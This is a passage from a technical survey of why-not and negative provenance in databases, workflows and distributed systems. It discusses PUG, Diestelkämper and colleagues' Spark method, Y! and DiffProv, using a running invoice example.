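Lee and colleagues prove that every failed derivation has the same chance of getting into the sample. The score combines two quantities. Completeness is the share of the failed derivations that match at least one pattern in the summary. Informativeness is the share of the open variables for which a pattern gives a definite value, averaged over the patterns. The score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

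`score = 2 · completeness · informativeness / (completeness + informativeness)`

A summary has to be judged on both informativeness and completeness, because the best summary by completeness alone would be a pattern made up entirely of placeholders, which covers everything without explaining any of it, and the best by informativeness alone would be a single derivation.

With only six listings, the scores can be worked out by hand. The pattern for shared apartments fills in one of the five open variables, so its informativeness is 0.2. It matches eight of the 2,160 derivations, a completeness of 0.004, and its score is about 0.007. Another pattern fills in the same value but covers derivations where both the listing and the availability are missing. It matches 622 derivations and scores about 0.24, even though it is almost entirely about apartments that don't exist.

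Lee and colleagues report that the pattern for shared apartments matches about 12.8% of the derivations in the full dataset. That is hard to reconcile with their definition, because a random id, name, property type and neighbourhood hardly ever belong to the same listing. Sampling has the same difficulty, because a sample of 100 derivations from the small example has only a 31% chance of containing any of the eight that matter, and such derivations are far rarer in the full dataset.

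Invoice 17 shows a different weakness. The natural summary, that no agent flagged it, matches all four derivations. But every value in that pattern was already in the question, so its informativeness is zero, which makes its score zero too. If the user allows up to three patterns, the best summary names three of the agents that didn't flag the invoice and leaves out the fourth. Questions about who failed to act would probably need a different score, but most of Lee and colleagues' method would still work with one.

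### How the summaries performed

Lee and colleagues tested the method on data about driving licences, films, crimes and scientific co-authors, and on a standard business benchmark, with up to 26 million rows. Summarising the complete why-not provenance never finished within the 30-minute limit, even for a table of 1,000 licences. With samples of 100 to 10,000 derivations, PUG could summarise the provenance for film questions with up to 10⁵² failed derivations and for artificial queries with about 10⁸⁰.

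With ten patterns, the summaries covered all the derivations of present rows but only about 75% of those of absent rows, and less for one query whose columns had many different values. These figures are upper bounds, since patterns can overlap and PUG does not count their matches exactly. Sampling changed the quality scores by at most about 2%, but for absent rows Lee and colleagues could compare the smaller samples only with their largest one, because computing the true value was infeasible.

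For a question about a witness to a trespass, PUG was about 100 times faster than Artemis on the two smallest datasets, and Artemis timed out on the larger ones. Artemis's top explanation had placeholders for everything the question left open, while PUG's summary included a pattern for sector 98 that covered about half of the derivations.

That pattern is more specific, but it may not mean much. Every value in a column occurs in equally many combinations, so a pattern's coverage depends heavily on how many values the column has. The query accepted only sectors above 97. If there were two such sectors, a pattern naming either one would cover about half the combinations.

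A method that returned a single derivation was about ten times faster than PUG on small datasets, but the gap narrowed above a million rows. None of the tests measured whether the summaries helped anyone find a fault.

Logical constraints can also shorten an explanation. Glavic, Köhler and colleagues (2015) argued for them in *Towards Constraint-based Explanations for Answers and Non-Answers* because lists of present and absent facts become too long to help users of databases of realistic size. A constraint such as "any price" or "any sector above 97" can stand for many facts, or even infinitely many, as in Artemis. According to Lee and colleagues, however, computing with constraints can become intractable.

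### A current tool without why-not questions

ProvSQL adds provenance to PostgreSQL, an open-source database. ProvSQL's *Feature-gap analysis*, a planning document from July 2026, states that the tool can explain why a row is in a result but not why one is absent. It rates both the demand for why-not explanations and the difficulty of adding them as high. Because there are so many failed derivations, it recommends computing only the part of the provenance relevant to a question, as PUG does, or a summary based on a sample.

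ProvSQL's *Changelog* (2026) lists no such feature in the releases from July to 1 November, but the October release adds a related one. If a query asks for the top ten rows, ProvSQL now also returns rows that would be in the top ten if some of the others were absent, each with the condition under which that would happen. For a row in eleventh place, this amounts to a why-not explanation. But ProvSQL considers only the absence of stored rows and gives any fact that is not stored a probability of zero, so it could not consider what would have happened if one of the four agents had flagged invoice 17.

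## What can be explained when the steps of a workflow are black boxes?

A workflow is a chain of programs in which each works on the output of the one before it. Chapman and Jagadish intended their method for workflows as well as database queries, so a picky step can be a whole program. *Why so? or Why no?*, a 2009 paper on causes of query results, repeats one of their examples, in which a shopper searches a bookshop's window display for something cheap and wonders why a book by Hrotsvit isn't in the result. The steps of that workflow only reject books, so a book that passes a step keeps its author and title, and an investigator can still recognise it.

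Besides rejecting items, many programs rename them, merge them or compute something new from them, often by rules that outsiders can't read. Such a program is a black box, because the investigator can see its inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other.

### When an item loses its name

Suppose the invoice company also prepares a monthly list of large payments for an auditor, starting from these invoices:

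| Invoice | Supplier | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Arden | $400 |
| 32 | Arden | $300 |
| 33 | Birch | $2,000 |

Three programs produce the list:

1. Check removes invoices from unknown suppliers. All three invoices pass.
2. Merge adds up each supplier's invoices and gives the total a payment number. Invoices 31 and 32 become payment P1 for $700, and invoice 33 becomes P2 for $2,000.
3. Select keeps payments of at least $1,000, so only P2 gets onto the list.

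The auditor asks why invoice 31 is missing. The investigator, who doesn't know the three rules, looks for the number 31 in each program's output. This search wrongly points to Merge as the picky step, because 31 is in Check's output but not in Merge's. Merge passed the $400 on as part of P1, which Select then removed. If the company replaced Merge with a program that kept invoices separate, invoice 31 would still be missing, because $400 is also below the limit.

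The investigator could instead rely on the usual provenance records for workflows. According to Davidson, Amsterdamer and colleagues (2011), these typically treat each module as a black box, with every output assumed to depend on all the inputs. Under that assumption, P2 depends on invoice 31 because Merge read both Arden's and Birch's invoices. P2 is on the final list, so invoice 31 appears to have reached the end, and tracing finds no picky step.

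Chapman and Jagadish's method avoids these errors only if each step preserves the attributes, or columns, that identify an item. The supplier's name might work as a substitute here, because if Merge keeps it, the investigator can follow Arden to P1 and see it disappear at Select. But if Arden also had a second, larger payment on the list, the name would be in the final result and the trace would fail again.

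### Recording the links

The investigator could follow invoice 31 correctly with a record of which inputs went into which outputs. For Merge, this record would link invoices 31 and 32 to P1, and invoice 33 to P2. The investigator doesn't need to know why Merge combined the invoices this way, as long as the program records the links.

If it doesn't, the investigator might run Merge again without invoice 31 and see which payment changes. P1 would fall from $700 to $300, which would reveal the link. This test can mislead if Merge keeps state from earlier runs, and Davidson and colleagues point out that a module's internal state can change between executions. Their solution is to describe what happens inside the modules in Pig Latin, a language for processing large datasets, so that the provenance includes the module's state and only the inputs that an output depends on.

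Few researchers have studied why-not questions about workflows. Belhajjame's four-page paper *On Answering Why-Not Queries Against Scientific Workflow Provenance* (2018) dropped the assumption that every step preserves the attributes of its input. *Towards dimensions and granularity in a unified workflow and data provenance framework* (2025) listed seven established types of question about workflow provenance and proposed adding "why not", which it described as new to the literature even though Belhajjame had already studied it. The mistake suggests that the earlier work had received little attention.

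### Two columns of addresses

Even when every step's rule is known, tracing can miss some obstacles, as it did for the planet Kepler78b. *To Not Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Diestelkämper, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this problem in Apache Spark, which processes large datasets across many computers. The pipeline steps are standard operators with known settings, such as the year in a filter or the column that an operator unpacks. The method looks for combinations of settings that would produce the missing answer.

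The example is a table in which each person has two lists of addresses, perhaps one for home addresses and one for work addresses.

| Name | Address1 | Address2 |
|---|---|---|
| Peter | New York 2010, Los Angeles 2019, Las Vegas 2017 | Los Angeles 2010, San Francisco 2018 |
| Sue | Los Angeles 2019, New York 2018 | Los Angeles 2019, New York 2018 |

An analyst wants a list of cities where people have worked since 2019. The pipeline unpacks address2 into one row per address, keeps rows from 2019 or later, drops every column except name and city, and groups the names by city. The result contains only Los Angeles, with Sue as the only name, but the analyst also expected New York.

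A method that follows only whole rows of the original table returns nothing, because Sue's row did contribute to the result through her Los Angeles address. If the method can also follow a single address inside a row, it traces Sue's New York address from 2018 to the filter, which removes it and is therefore the picky step.

That explanation is correct if address2 contains the work addresses. But the analyst may have confused the two columns, in which case the pipeline should have unpacked address1. Making that change alone doesn't bring New York back, because the New York addresses in address1 date from 2010 and 2018. The possible changes have these results:

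| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Los Angeles: Sue |
| Lower the year to 2018 | Los Angeles: Sue; New York: Sue; San Francisco: Peter |
| Unpack address1 | Los Angeles: Peter, Sue |
| Unpack address1 and lower the year to 2018 | Los Angeles: Peter, Sue; New York: Sue |

Diestelkämper and colleagues' method returns two explanations, the filter alone and the filter together with the unpacking step. It keeps the second, even though changing the filter is enough, because it discards a repair only if another one changes no additional operators and disturbs the rest of the result no more than it does. Changing only the filter alters fewer operators but adds a new city, San Francisco, to the result, whereas changing both steps only adds Peter's name to a city already on the list.

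### Searching for combinations

The method has four stages:

1. It works backwards from the missing answer to find the input columns that could have supplied it.
2. It lists alternative versions of the pipeline that use other columns. A person or a separate matching tool has to suggest which columns might be interchangeable. In the example, two versions make sense, one that takes everything from address2 and one that takes everything from address1.
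3. It runs the data through all the versions together. When a filter would normally remove a row, the method keeps the row and marks it as removed. After each step, it also checks again whether a row could still contribute to the missing answer. Once the pipeline has unpacked Sue's addresses, the New York row could, but the Los Angeles row could not.
4. For each version, it collects the steps that removed a row on its way to the missing answer, and adds any steps whose columns that version changed.

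Keeping the removed rows reveals the later obstacles that Chapman and Jagadish's trace misses.

Finding all the best explanations is NP-hard, so Diestelkämper and colleagues use an approximation. Each explanation it returns is a set of steps that can be changed to produce the missing answer, but it may miss other explanations. For example, it tries looser filters but not stricter ones, and it never replaces one kind of calculation with another, such as a sum with an average.

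### What it found, and at what cost

Diestelkämper and colleagues tried the method on 16 questions about tweets, computer science publications and a standard business benchmark. They compared it with Chapman and Jagadish's tracing method, which they extended to handle nested data and large datasets. The extended method returned 12 explanations in total, while the new method returned 48, or 21 without alternative columns.

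A larger number of explanations is not necessarily better. Of the 48 explanations, 11 are for a single question, and they include every possible combination of its three filters, although only one filter was wrong.

Seven of the questions give better evidence because Diestelkämper and colleagues deliberately put errors into those queries and so knew the right explanation. Tracing identified exactly the faulty steps in one of the seven cases. The new method did so in all seven with alternative columns, and in three without them. However, it ranked the right explanation first only twice, and once ranked it fourth.

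In one case from the extended version of Diestelkämper and colleagues' paper, a query counted each author's articles and found none for an author who should have had at least five. The query read titles from a field that is empty for over 99% of them. Tracing returned no explanation, but the new method identified the step that unpacked the wrong field.

In another case, a customer was missing from a report on revenue lost through returned goods. The query contained three errors: a wrong code for returned items, wrong dates, and a tax figure in place of a discount. Tracing identified only the join between customers and orders as the cause. Changing that join would have put the customer into the report with no revenue, but the expected result was a customer with some revenue. The new method's last explanation included all three faulty steps.

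These results depend on good suggestions for alternative columns. For each of the ten questions about tweets and publications, Diestelkämper and colleagues supplied one alternative, and their descriptions show that it was the column the query should have used. A developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong would have to consider more candidates, and each adds to the running time.

The method is slow even with one alternative. On a cluster with 50 Spark processes of 16 GB each, it took between 2.4 and 78.2 times as long as the original queries on tweets and publications. For the business benchmark, which had up to 12 versions per query, the factor rose to 105.2. Running time grew in proportion to the data between 100 and 500 GB, but one query exceeded the two-hour limit on larger inputs, and another could not run on more than 100 GB because of limitations in Spark.

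### The last place an item appeared

Diestelkämper and colleagues' method can't explain a step whose settings are unknown, because it needs a list of what someone could change about each operator. Its explanations depend on which changes that list permits. In a test on the crime database, for example, older methods identified a join as the cause of a missing witness. This method did not, because the join could only be repaired by pairing every row on one side with every row on the other, which the researchers didn't count as a valid change. Its explanation was that the query should take the description from the clothes column instead of the hair column.

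Even when a step is a black box, tracing can show where an item last appeared if someone has stored each step's output and the links between inputs and outputs. In the invoice workflow, these records would show that P1 entered Select and didn't come out. They would not show whether Select has a limit of $1,000, excludes Arden for some other reason, or crashed before it reached P1. They also could not show whether a fourth program would have removed P1 too, because P1 never reached it.

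A language model used as a workflow step is a black box of this kind. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) presents BLIP, a system that computes provenance for a single call to a language model, and leaves whole workflows to future work. This provenance could help an investigator follow an invoice through a model that summarises or merges its input, but it can't explain a missing flag. If the reviewer at the invoice company had received invoice 17 and not flagged it, the records could show that this happened but not why.

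## How can a distributed system explain an event that never happened?

A computer network is easier to explain than a workflow of black boxes in one respect, because an engineer with the code can read the rules that decide where each message goes. But the relevant facts are spread across many machines, change from one second to the next, and often depend on messages from other machines. Negative provenance is why-not provenance for events that did not happen in such a distributed system. Wu and colleagues surveyed mailing lists and found that network faults often first appear as the absence of an expected event. They then built Y! to record and query negative provenance.

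### A web server without requests

Their main example is a small network with three switches in a row. S1 connects to the internet, S2 to a DNS server (which looks up the numerical addresses of websites), and S3 to a web server. Each switch has a table of flow entries, which specify the port through which it forwards a given kind of packet. If no entry matches a packet, the switch sends the packet to a central program, the controller, which can then install a new entry. Network engineers call this design software-defined networking.

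The administrator programmed the controller to install a general, low-priority entry for DNS traffic and a specific, high-priority entry for web requests. The network works when both entries are in place. But if the general entry is installed first, it also matches web requests, and S2 sends them to the DNS server. Because S2 has found a match, it doesn't contact the controller, so the controller never installs the specific entry. This could happen after both entries expire during a quiet period.

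The administrator can see only that the web server receives no requests. The provenance of earlier requests does not help, because it contains only the correct, specific entry.

### What the log contains

Y! treats the network as a database whose tables are on different machines, or nodes. Its rules are in Network Datalog, a version of Datalog in which the symbol @ marks the node that holds a tuple. The invoice company's rules could look like this if each agent ran on its own machine, the escalation software ran on a server named desk, and nobody could mute a case:

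`flag(@desk,A,C) :- raised(@A,C)`

`escalate(@desk,C) :- flag(@desk,A,C)`

The first rule sends a flag from agent A's machine to the desk, and the second escalates the case there.

While the system runs, Y! logs an entry whenever a tuple appears or disappears. The entry contains the tuple, the node, the time and the reason, which is either a rule or the node that sent the tuple. It also contains a count of the tuple's derivations, because a tuple can have several at once and disappears only when the last one fails. If the reviewer flags invoice 12, the desk's log records the flag, the time, the reviewer as the sender and a count of 1.

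From this log Y! can reconstruct ten types of positive event. Wu and colleagues give each a negative counterpart:

| Positive event | Negative counterpart |
|---|---|
| A tuple existed from t₁ to t₂ | It never existed between t₁ and t₂ |
| Someone inserted or deleted a base tuple at time t | Nobody did so between t₁ and t₂ |
| A tuple gained or lost a derivation at time t | It never did so between t₁ and t₂ |
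| A tuple appeared or disappeared on a node at time t | It never did so between t₁ and t₂ |
| A node sent or received a message at time t | It never did so between t₁ and t₂ |
| A message took time d to arrive | It did not arrive between t₁ and t₂ |

A negative event always needs a time interval, whereas most positive events happen at a particular moment. Even a busy server has moments without requests, so the absence of a request at exactly second 15 would mean little. To explain why none arrived between seconds 15 and 185, Y! has to rule out everything that could have delivered one during that period.

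The intervals also make it impossible to store the provenance in advance. The graph would need a node for every tuple that could exist and every interval in which it was absent, and a tuple that was absent for an hour was also absent in every shorter interval within that hour. Y! therefore stores only the log and builds the part of the graph needed to answer a question.

### Working backwards from an absence

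The user starts with any interval in which something was missing. The interval doesn't have to cover the whole absence or include its cause. Y! then applies the following steps repeatedly:

1. **A tuple did not exist on a node.** Y! checks whether it had existed earlier. If so, the explanation is that it disappeared at a certain time and did not appear again. If not, it had never appeared.
2. **A tuple never appeared.** If it is a base tuple, nobody inserted it, and this branch ends. If the node derives such tuples itself, every rule that could have derived it failed. If such tuples come from other nodes, the node never received it.
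3. **A rule failed.** Y! selects missing conditions that together account for the failure over the whole interval, and returns to step 1 for each.
4. **A node never received a message.** For each possible sender, Y! finds the periods in which it did not send the message, along with any message that it sent but that did not arrive in the interval.
5. **A node never sent a message.** Usually the tuple never appeared there, which leads back to step 2. But the tuple may also have been there all along, since a node announces a tuple only when it first appears.

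If one of these steps leads to something that did happen, such as the disappearance of a flow entry, Y! continues with ordinary provenance.

The desk derives escalate tuples itself, but its rule never produced escalate(17) because the desk had no flag for invoice 17. Flags come from other nodes, so Y! would check all four agents and find that none had sent one. Each agent's machine sends a flag only if the agent has raised it. A raised flag is a base tuple, so the explanation would end in four branches, each showing that an agent did not raise a flag that week.

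### Who could have sent it, and when

Step 4 needs a list of possible senders. The simplest list contains every node with a rule that could derive the missing tuple, but then the explanation needs a branch for each node. Y! can shorten the list with other information, such as the fact that messages in a routing protocol come only from direct neighbours. Wu and colleagues suggest that the content of a message could narrow the list further, since a route whose path starts at network 7 should come from a router in network 7, but they did not pursue this.

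At the invoice company, the list of senders would be the roster of agents, and if an agent were missing from the roster, a reader could not tell from the explanation.

Y! also needs to know how far back to search, because a message may spend some time in the network. It uses a constant, Δmax, for the longest time that a message can be on its way and still be accepted by the recipient. To explain why nothing arrived between t₁ and t₂, it examines what each sender did in this interval:

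`[t₁ − Δmax, t₂]`

If Δmax is two seconds, the search for requests missing from second 15 onwards starts at second 13. Any request sent before then would have arrived too early or too late to matter.

If a sender did send the message, the explanation includes when it was sent and how long it was delayed. The published algorithm finds the delay by looking up when the message arrived, which works if it arrived outside the interval. If the network lost the message, the log has no arrival to look up, so that step would need to be extended.

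### Choosing among several reasons

When a rule fails for several reasons, Y! tries to include only the one that is easiest to explain. Suppose tuple A requires B, C and D, and all three are missing. If B and D are missing because of complicated events on other nodes, while C is a base tuple that nobody inserted, Y! explains only why C is missing. It usually can't tell in advance which explanation will be shortest, so it estimates by looking a few levels ahead.

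The choice is harder when a rule has variables. Suppose the company escalated a case only if an agent flagged it on a day when a manager was on duty:

`escalate(C) :- flag(C,D), duty(D)`

If nobody flagged invoice 17 from Monday to Thursday, and no manager was on duty from Wednesday to Friday, the rule fails on all five days. The missing flags explain Monday and Tuesday, the missing manager explains Friday, and either could explain Wednesday and Thursday. Y! has to divide the days between the two reasons so that the whole explanation stays short.

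Finding the best division is NP-hard in general. Y! uses a greedy method that first takes the reason covering the most cases, here the missing flags for Monday to Thursday, and then covers the rest. If two reasons cover equally many cases, it explores both for a few steps and picks the simpler one.

Lee and colleagues classed Y! among the methods that follow only one failed derivation or part of it, but this doesn't match Wu and colleagues' algorithm. The algorithm includes every rule and every possible sender, and the reasons it chooses must together cover all values of the variables. It leaves out the additional reasons why the same derivation failed. For invoice 17, it would include all four agents.

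### From the web server to a DNS packet

Wu and colleagues built the example network in a simulator and asked Y! why no web requests had reached the web server between seconds 15 and 185. In outline, the explanation was:

1. The web server received no requests because S2 had no flow entry to forward them in its direction.
2. The controller would have installed that entry only in response to a web request. Such requests reached the network only at seconds 81, 82 and 83.
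3. Another flow entry on S2 already matched these requests and forwarded them through a different port, so S2 did not pass them to the controller.
4. That entry came from a policy that an earlier DNS packet had triggered at second 62.

During most of the 170 seconds, no requests reached the server because none had entered the network. The wrong flow entry explains only why the requests at seconds 81 to 83 did not reach it.

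The explanation begins with the missing requests and the missing flow entry, and ends with a packet that did arrive. Like the muting of invoice 14, the packet's arrival gives the administrator an actual event to trace. But the packet itself was harmless, and the administrator still has to recognise that the fault is in the controller program, which works only if packets arrive in the right order.

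A later example by Chen and colleagues begins with the same question but reaches a different explanation. The last switch before the web server had a correct flow entry but received no requests. Another switch further back received them but could not forward them, because its flow entry had disappeared and nobody had configured a new one. The explanation ends with a missing line of configuration, much as the explanation for invoice 17 ends with missing flags.

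### When an explanation counts as correct

Wu and colleagues prove that Y!'s explanations have three properties before simplification:

- **Soundness:** Everything in the explanation agrees with what happened. Y! can't explain a missing tuple by a message that nobody sent.
- **Completeness:** The explanation is sufficient. If the system ran again with the same external inputs, the missing event could not occur.
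- **Minimality:** Every part of the explanation is necessary. Removing any of it would make the explanation unsound or incomplete.

There can be several minimal explanations of different lengths, so a minimal explanation may not be the shortest. In the proof of completeness, the network's effect on messages is an external input, so the proof doesn't cover what would have happened if a delayed message had arrived on time.

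Base tuples are external inputs too, so the explanation for invoice 17 would count as complete even though it ends at the four missing flags.

### Nine questions

Wu and colleagues tested Y! on seven faults. Three are in software-defined networks with four hosts and three switches each. The other four are real BGP cases that they took from their mailing-list survey and recreated with 4 to 18 simulated routers. BGP is the protocol that the networks making up the internet use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach.

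| Fault | Why-not question | Main obstacle in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overly general flow entry | Why does the web server get no requests? | A flow entry that an earlier DNS packet triggered |
| Spoofed hardware address | Why does a host get no replies from the DNS server? | An earlier packet from a malicious machine using the host's address |
| Wrong firewall rules | Why can't internal users reach the database? | A flow entry that drops their requests |
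| New link elsewhere | Why does network 2 have no route to network 7? | A shorter route that a network on the old path prefers |
| Black hole | Why can't one host reach another? | A false route from a network with no connection to the destination |
| Link failure | Why can't a provider reach another network? | A broken link several networks away |
| Outdated address filter | Why can't a network reach a particular site? | A filter that rejects the route |

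The other two of the nine questions are positive. They ask why a host received a certain packet and why the database received connections from the internet.

Comparing a network before and after a fault can be misleading, as the example of the new link shows. Network 2 had reached network 7 through networks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. It lost this route after networks 8 and 9 connected to each other, even though neither was on the path and nothing on the path had broken. According to Y!'s explanation, the new link gave network 3 a shorter route through network 8. But network 3 advertises to network 1 only the routes it learns from its own paying customers, and network 8 was not a customer. When network 3 switched to the shorter route, it stopped offering network 1 a route to network 7, so network 1 had none to offer network 2.

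The explanations for the link failure and the address filter differ only at the end. In both, a network lost its route because its neighbour had stopped offering one, and that neighbour had stopped because its own neighbour had, and so on through a chain of networks. The chain ends at a link that is down in the first case, and in the second at a network that still receives the route but rejects it. An explanation that stopped after two or three networks would not distinguish the two faults.

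Wu and colleagues report that Y! gave the correct response in all four BGP cases, but they had set up every fault themselves and knew what to look for. They did not test whether Y! helped network operators find faults faster, and they had no experience with it in a large deployment.

### Making the answers readable

Before simplification, the nine answers were graphs of 55 to 386 vertices, each representing one event or absence. Most had many small branches and a few long chains, in which a message did or didn't pass from one node to the next.

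Y! first prunes the branches. It stops following a branch whose conditions contradict each other, merges duplicates, and omits things that rarely or never change, such as the network's wiring. Programmers can also supply assertions. If a programmer specifies that a value is always between 0 and 4, Y! doesn't explain why 5 is absent. This saves space, but if the assertion is wrong, Y! could remove the branch that matters. Pruning generally removed about half the vertices.

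Y! then combines the vertices in a chain. If a packet failed to cross six switches, the full graph contains a separate explanation for each switch, which is that the switch did not send the packet because it had not received it. Y! replaces these explanations with a single vertex, which the user can expand. It also groups long periods in which nothing relevant happened, which draws attention to the few moments when a triggering packet did arrive. After both steps, the answers had between 4 and 24 vertices.

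The simplified answers stayed short as the distance between client and server grew. In a tree-shaped network with 15 switches, the full answer to the question about the web server grew from 250 to 386 vertices when the distance increased from two to six hops. In an additional test, Wu and colleagues placed up to 34 hops between the client and the server in a single line, and the full answer grew from 363 to 820 vertices. The simplified answer had 16 vertices at every distance in both tests.

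These tests suit Y!'s method of simplification because a longer path mostly adds links to a chain. In the tree-shaped network, the number of possible sources also grew, but Y! pruned the extra ones because they were inconsistent with the state of the network. When many senders could have acted, as at the invoice company, Y! can't prune them on those grounds. Forty silent agents would probably still need forty branches, unless Y! also had a way to group them.

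### What it costs

Looking up absences takes more work than looking up events. With ordinary provenance, a system can store a pointer from each event to its causes and follow it. An absence has no entry to hold a pointer, so Y! has to search ranges of the log, for instance to check whether a certain tuple existed at any time between seconds 15 and 185. Each node therefore keeps two indexes for every table, one for current tuples and one for past tuples. Both indexes group nearby times and values so that Y! can search a range quickly.

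On a workstation with 16 GB of memory, the slowest of the nine questions took 0.33 seconds to answer. Most of that time went into searching the index and the recorded packets. In larger simulated networks, with up to about 55 switches, lookups still took less than a second.

The running costs depended on the prototype. Wu and colleagues based the first on RapidNet, a research system that runs Network Datalog programs directly, and wrote the second as an extension to Trema, a framework for programming controllers:

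| Measure | RapidNet prototype | Trema extension |
|---|---|---|
| Latency with Y! | 62.63 ms (95th percentile) | 33 microseconds (average) |
| Increase in latency | 29% | 1.6% |
| Throughput with Y! | 48.4 requests per second | 100,540 messages per second |
| Decrease in throughput | 14% | 8.9% |

RapidNet was slow even without Y!, so the second column better shows how much overhead recording adds to a fast controller. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair because they adapted one Trema program by hand, whereas the RapidNet prototype works with any program.

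Each recorded packet takes 120 bytes, because Y! stores only the header, and each change to a flow table takes about 450 bytes. Wu and colleagues estimated the storage needed for a network of 400 switches that each handle 45 packets per second, with a controller that creates 1,200 flow entries per second. Such a network would produce about 2.7 MB of records per second, or 350 GB in 36 hours, which fits easily on a 1 TB disk.

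But in a busy data centre with 400 switches that each carry a gigabit of traffic per second, the same method would record about 30 GB per second and fill that disk in just over half a minute. Searching the recorded packets could take minutes. Wu and colleagues suggest filters and a time index to reduce the overhead. Three years later, Chen and colleagues still listed recording high-speed traffic as an open problem.

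### The rules have to be available

Y! can explain why a rule failed only if it has the rule. Neither kind of network in the tests ran on Network Datalog, so Wu and colleagues had to get the rules in other ways.

For software-defined networks, the researchers automatically translated controller programs written in the Pyretic language. The translator handled only part of the language, and they checked that each fault also occurred in the original version. For BGP, they wrote rules that describe how a network normally chooses routes. Y! can replay messages from unmodified routers through these rules to infer why each router made its decisions. These explanations are accurate only to the extent that the rules match the routers' actual behaviour.

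The rules are harder to obtain for other components. In *Debugging Distributed Systems with Why-Across-Time Provenance*, Whittaker, Teodoropol and colleagues (2018) find that a tool often can't extract the rules from a component's code because the code is too large and complex. They propose that developers instead describe how a component's outputs depend on its earlier inputs. This is often straightforward for components with simple interfaces, such as a store in which users save and look up values.

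A question about something that did happen can also turn into a why-not question. In one of Whittaker and colleagues' examples, set on an invented social network, Ava removes Bob from her friends and then insults him in a post, which Bob sees. One server had handled the removal, and another had handled the post and shown it to Bob. The developer can trace why Bob saw the post, but Whittaker and colleagues argue that the real question is why Ava's earlier request had no effect on what he saw.

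### What the program should have done

Even with all the rules, Y! has no information about what a program was supposed to do. If a mistake in the program prevents an event, Y! shows how the program prevented it. Wu and colleagues leave it to the operator to decide whether the program should have behaved differently. In the firewall example, Y! finds the entry that drops internal users' requests, but it can't determine whether that entry is a mistake, because firewalls are supposed to drop some requests. Y! can also find a wrong setting, but it can't identify who changed it unless someone has added that information to the log.

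The limit matters most when a rule is missing. Oldenburg, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed It For You*, call such faults errors of omission and observe that they leave "no offending line of code to point to". In their example, a main server stores clients' data and copies it to backup servers, but confirms each request without waiting for the backups. If the main server crashes and the copies get lost on the way, the client has a confirmation for data that no longer exists. The program lacks a rule that makes the server wait for the backups before confirming.

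Their tool, Nemo, requires the programmer to specify correct behaviour in the same language as the program. For the backup system, the specification is that if a client has received a confirmation, a working server must have stored the data. Nemo combines the provenance of both halves of this statement to work out which rule might be missing. Oldenburg and colleagues tested it on six protocols, and for each one it either generated a repair or directed the programmer to the cause.

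The invoice company could similarly specify that if it has paid an invoice on two different days, it must have escalated the case. This would give a tool a basis for treating the missing escalation rule as a fault.

The group that built Y! also used negative provenance to find repairs. Their method, meta provenance, treats the program's code as data, so a why-not question can lead to a change in the code as well as the configuration. There can be infinitely many such changes. Chen and colleagues describe how the method ranks them by plausibility, based on the errors programmers tend to make, and tests the best candidates on recorded traffic to check whether they cause new problems elsewhere. *Extending Provenance For Deep Diagnosis Of Distributed Systems* (2017), a doctoral dissertation, adds a third extension for events that happen too late, such as slow responses.

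### Where the records end

Internet traffic crosses networks with different owners, and some of them may not use Y!, in which case an explanation stops at the first network without it. An investigator might learn that a neighbouring network stopped offering a route, but not why. In the link failure, the broken link was several networks away from the provider that had lost its connection, so the explanation would not have reached it if any network along the way had not used Y!.

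Y! can save space by deleting all log entries from before a cut-off date, but this also limits what it can explain. If an old tuple is missing from the log, it may never have existed, or Y! may have deleted it. Y! therefore marks any part of an explanation that reaches back beyond the cut-off as potentially incomplete. If the invoice company kept only three days of records, investigators a week later could not establish that nobody had flagged invoice 17.

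Recent debugging tools still tend to start from something visible. *Wherefore Art Thou?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Lumos, which records the history of a fault in a running system and reduces throughput by about 10% at high loads. To start it, the developer specifies where the fault appears, such as the line where a program crashes. In one of its two test cases, a file system reported an error because two copies of a block of data had different version numbers. This happened because the program had never deleted an outdated entry from a queue.

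## Can a case that worked explain one that did not?

An explanation from Y! can be complete and still leave the operator to work out which part of it is the mistake. Often the operator also knows of a similar case in which the expected event did happen. *The Good, the Bad, and the Differences* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how such a case helps with the example of a bus that arrives at 5:05 instead of 5:00. If a passenger asks why it arrived at 5:05, a complete explanation lists every stop on the route. If the passenger asks why it arrived at 5:05 today but at 5:00 yesterday, the explanation can leave out everything the two journeys have in common, which may leave only a traffic jam at one stop.

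Chen and colleagues call the successful case a reference event and their method differential provenance. Their algorithm, DiffProv, looks for changes that would have made the failed case turn out like the reference event.

### Why subtracting the graphs fails

In their main example, an operator wants requests from untrusted addresses to go to web server 1, where a security device inspects the traffic. All other requests should go to server 2. The untrusted range has 512 addresses, from 4.3.2.0 to 4.3.3.255, but the operator mistakenly writes a flow entry that covers only the first 256. A request from 4.3.2.1 therefore reaches server 1, but one from 4.3.3.1 goes to server 2.

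The operator asks why the second request did not reach server 1 and gives the first as a reference. The provenance graph of the misdirected request has 201 vertices, and the reference graph has 156. A plain comparison, meant to produce a short list by removing the vertices they share, returns 278 differences, which is more than the number of vertices in either graph.

Some of the differences are trivial, such as different timestamps. Most arise because the two requests take different paths after switch S2, passing through different switches and matching different flow entries, each with its own history. One faulty entry causes all of these path-related differences, and the comparison lists them alongside it.

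### Finding the first divergence

DiffProv relies on the network being largely deterministic, so that the same packet in the same conditions takes the same path. This lets it calculate what would have happened if one thing had been different. It works as follows:

1. **Find the triggers.** Starting from each outcome, DiffProv goes back to whichever cause appeared last, then to the last cause of that, until it reaches an outside event. Here the two triggers are the requests entering the network. If the triggers are of different types, it stops with an error.
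2. **Match the details.** The requests have different addresses, so later tuples will differ too. DiffProv records how each value in the reference depends on its trigger, and uses these formulas to calculate the equivalent value for the failed case.
3. **Move forward from the triggers.** At each step, it checks whether the failed case contains the equivalent of the next tuple in the reference. The first one missing marks the divergence.
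4. **Make the missing tuple appear.** DiffProv looks up how the reference derived its version of the tuple and works back to the base tuples that the failed case would need. It changes only those that the operator has marked as changeable, such as configuration settings.
5. **Replay.** It applies the change to a copy of the system, runs the copy forward, and continues until the two cases match. The answer is the list of changes.

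A small example from the paper shows the calculation. The rule is:

`C(x, y², z+1) :- A(x,y), B(x,y,z)`

| Case | Trigger | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | A(2,2) | B(2,2,4) | C(2,4,5) |
| Failed | A(1,2) | B(1,2,3) | C(1,4,4) |

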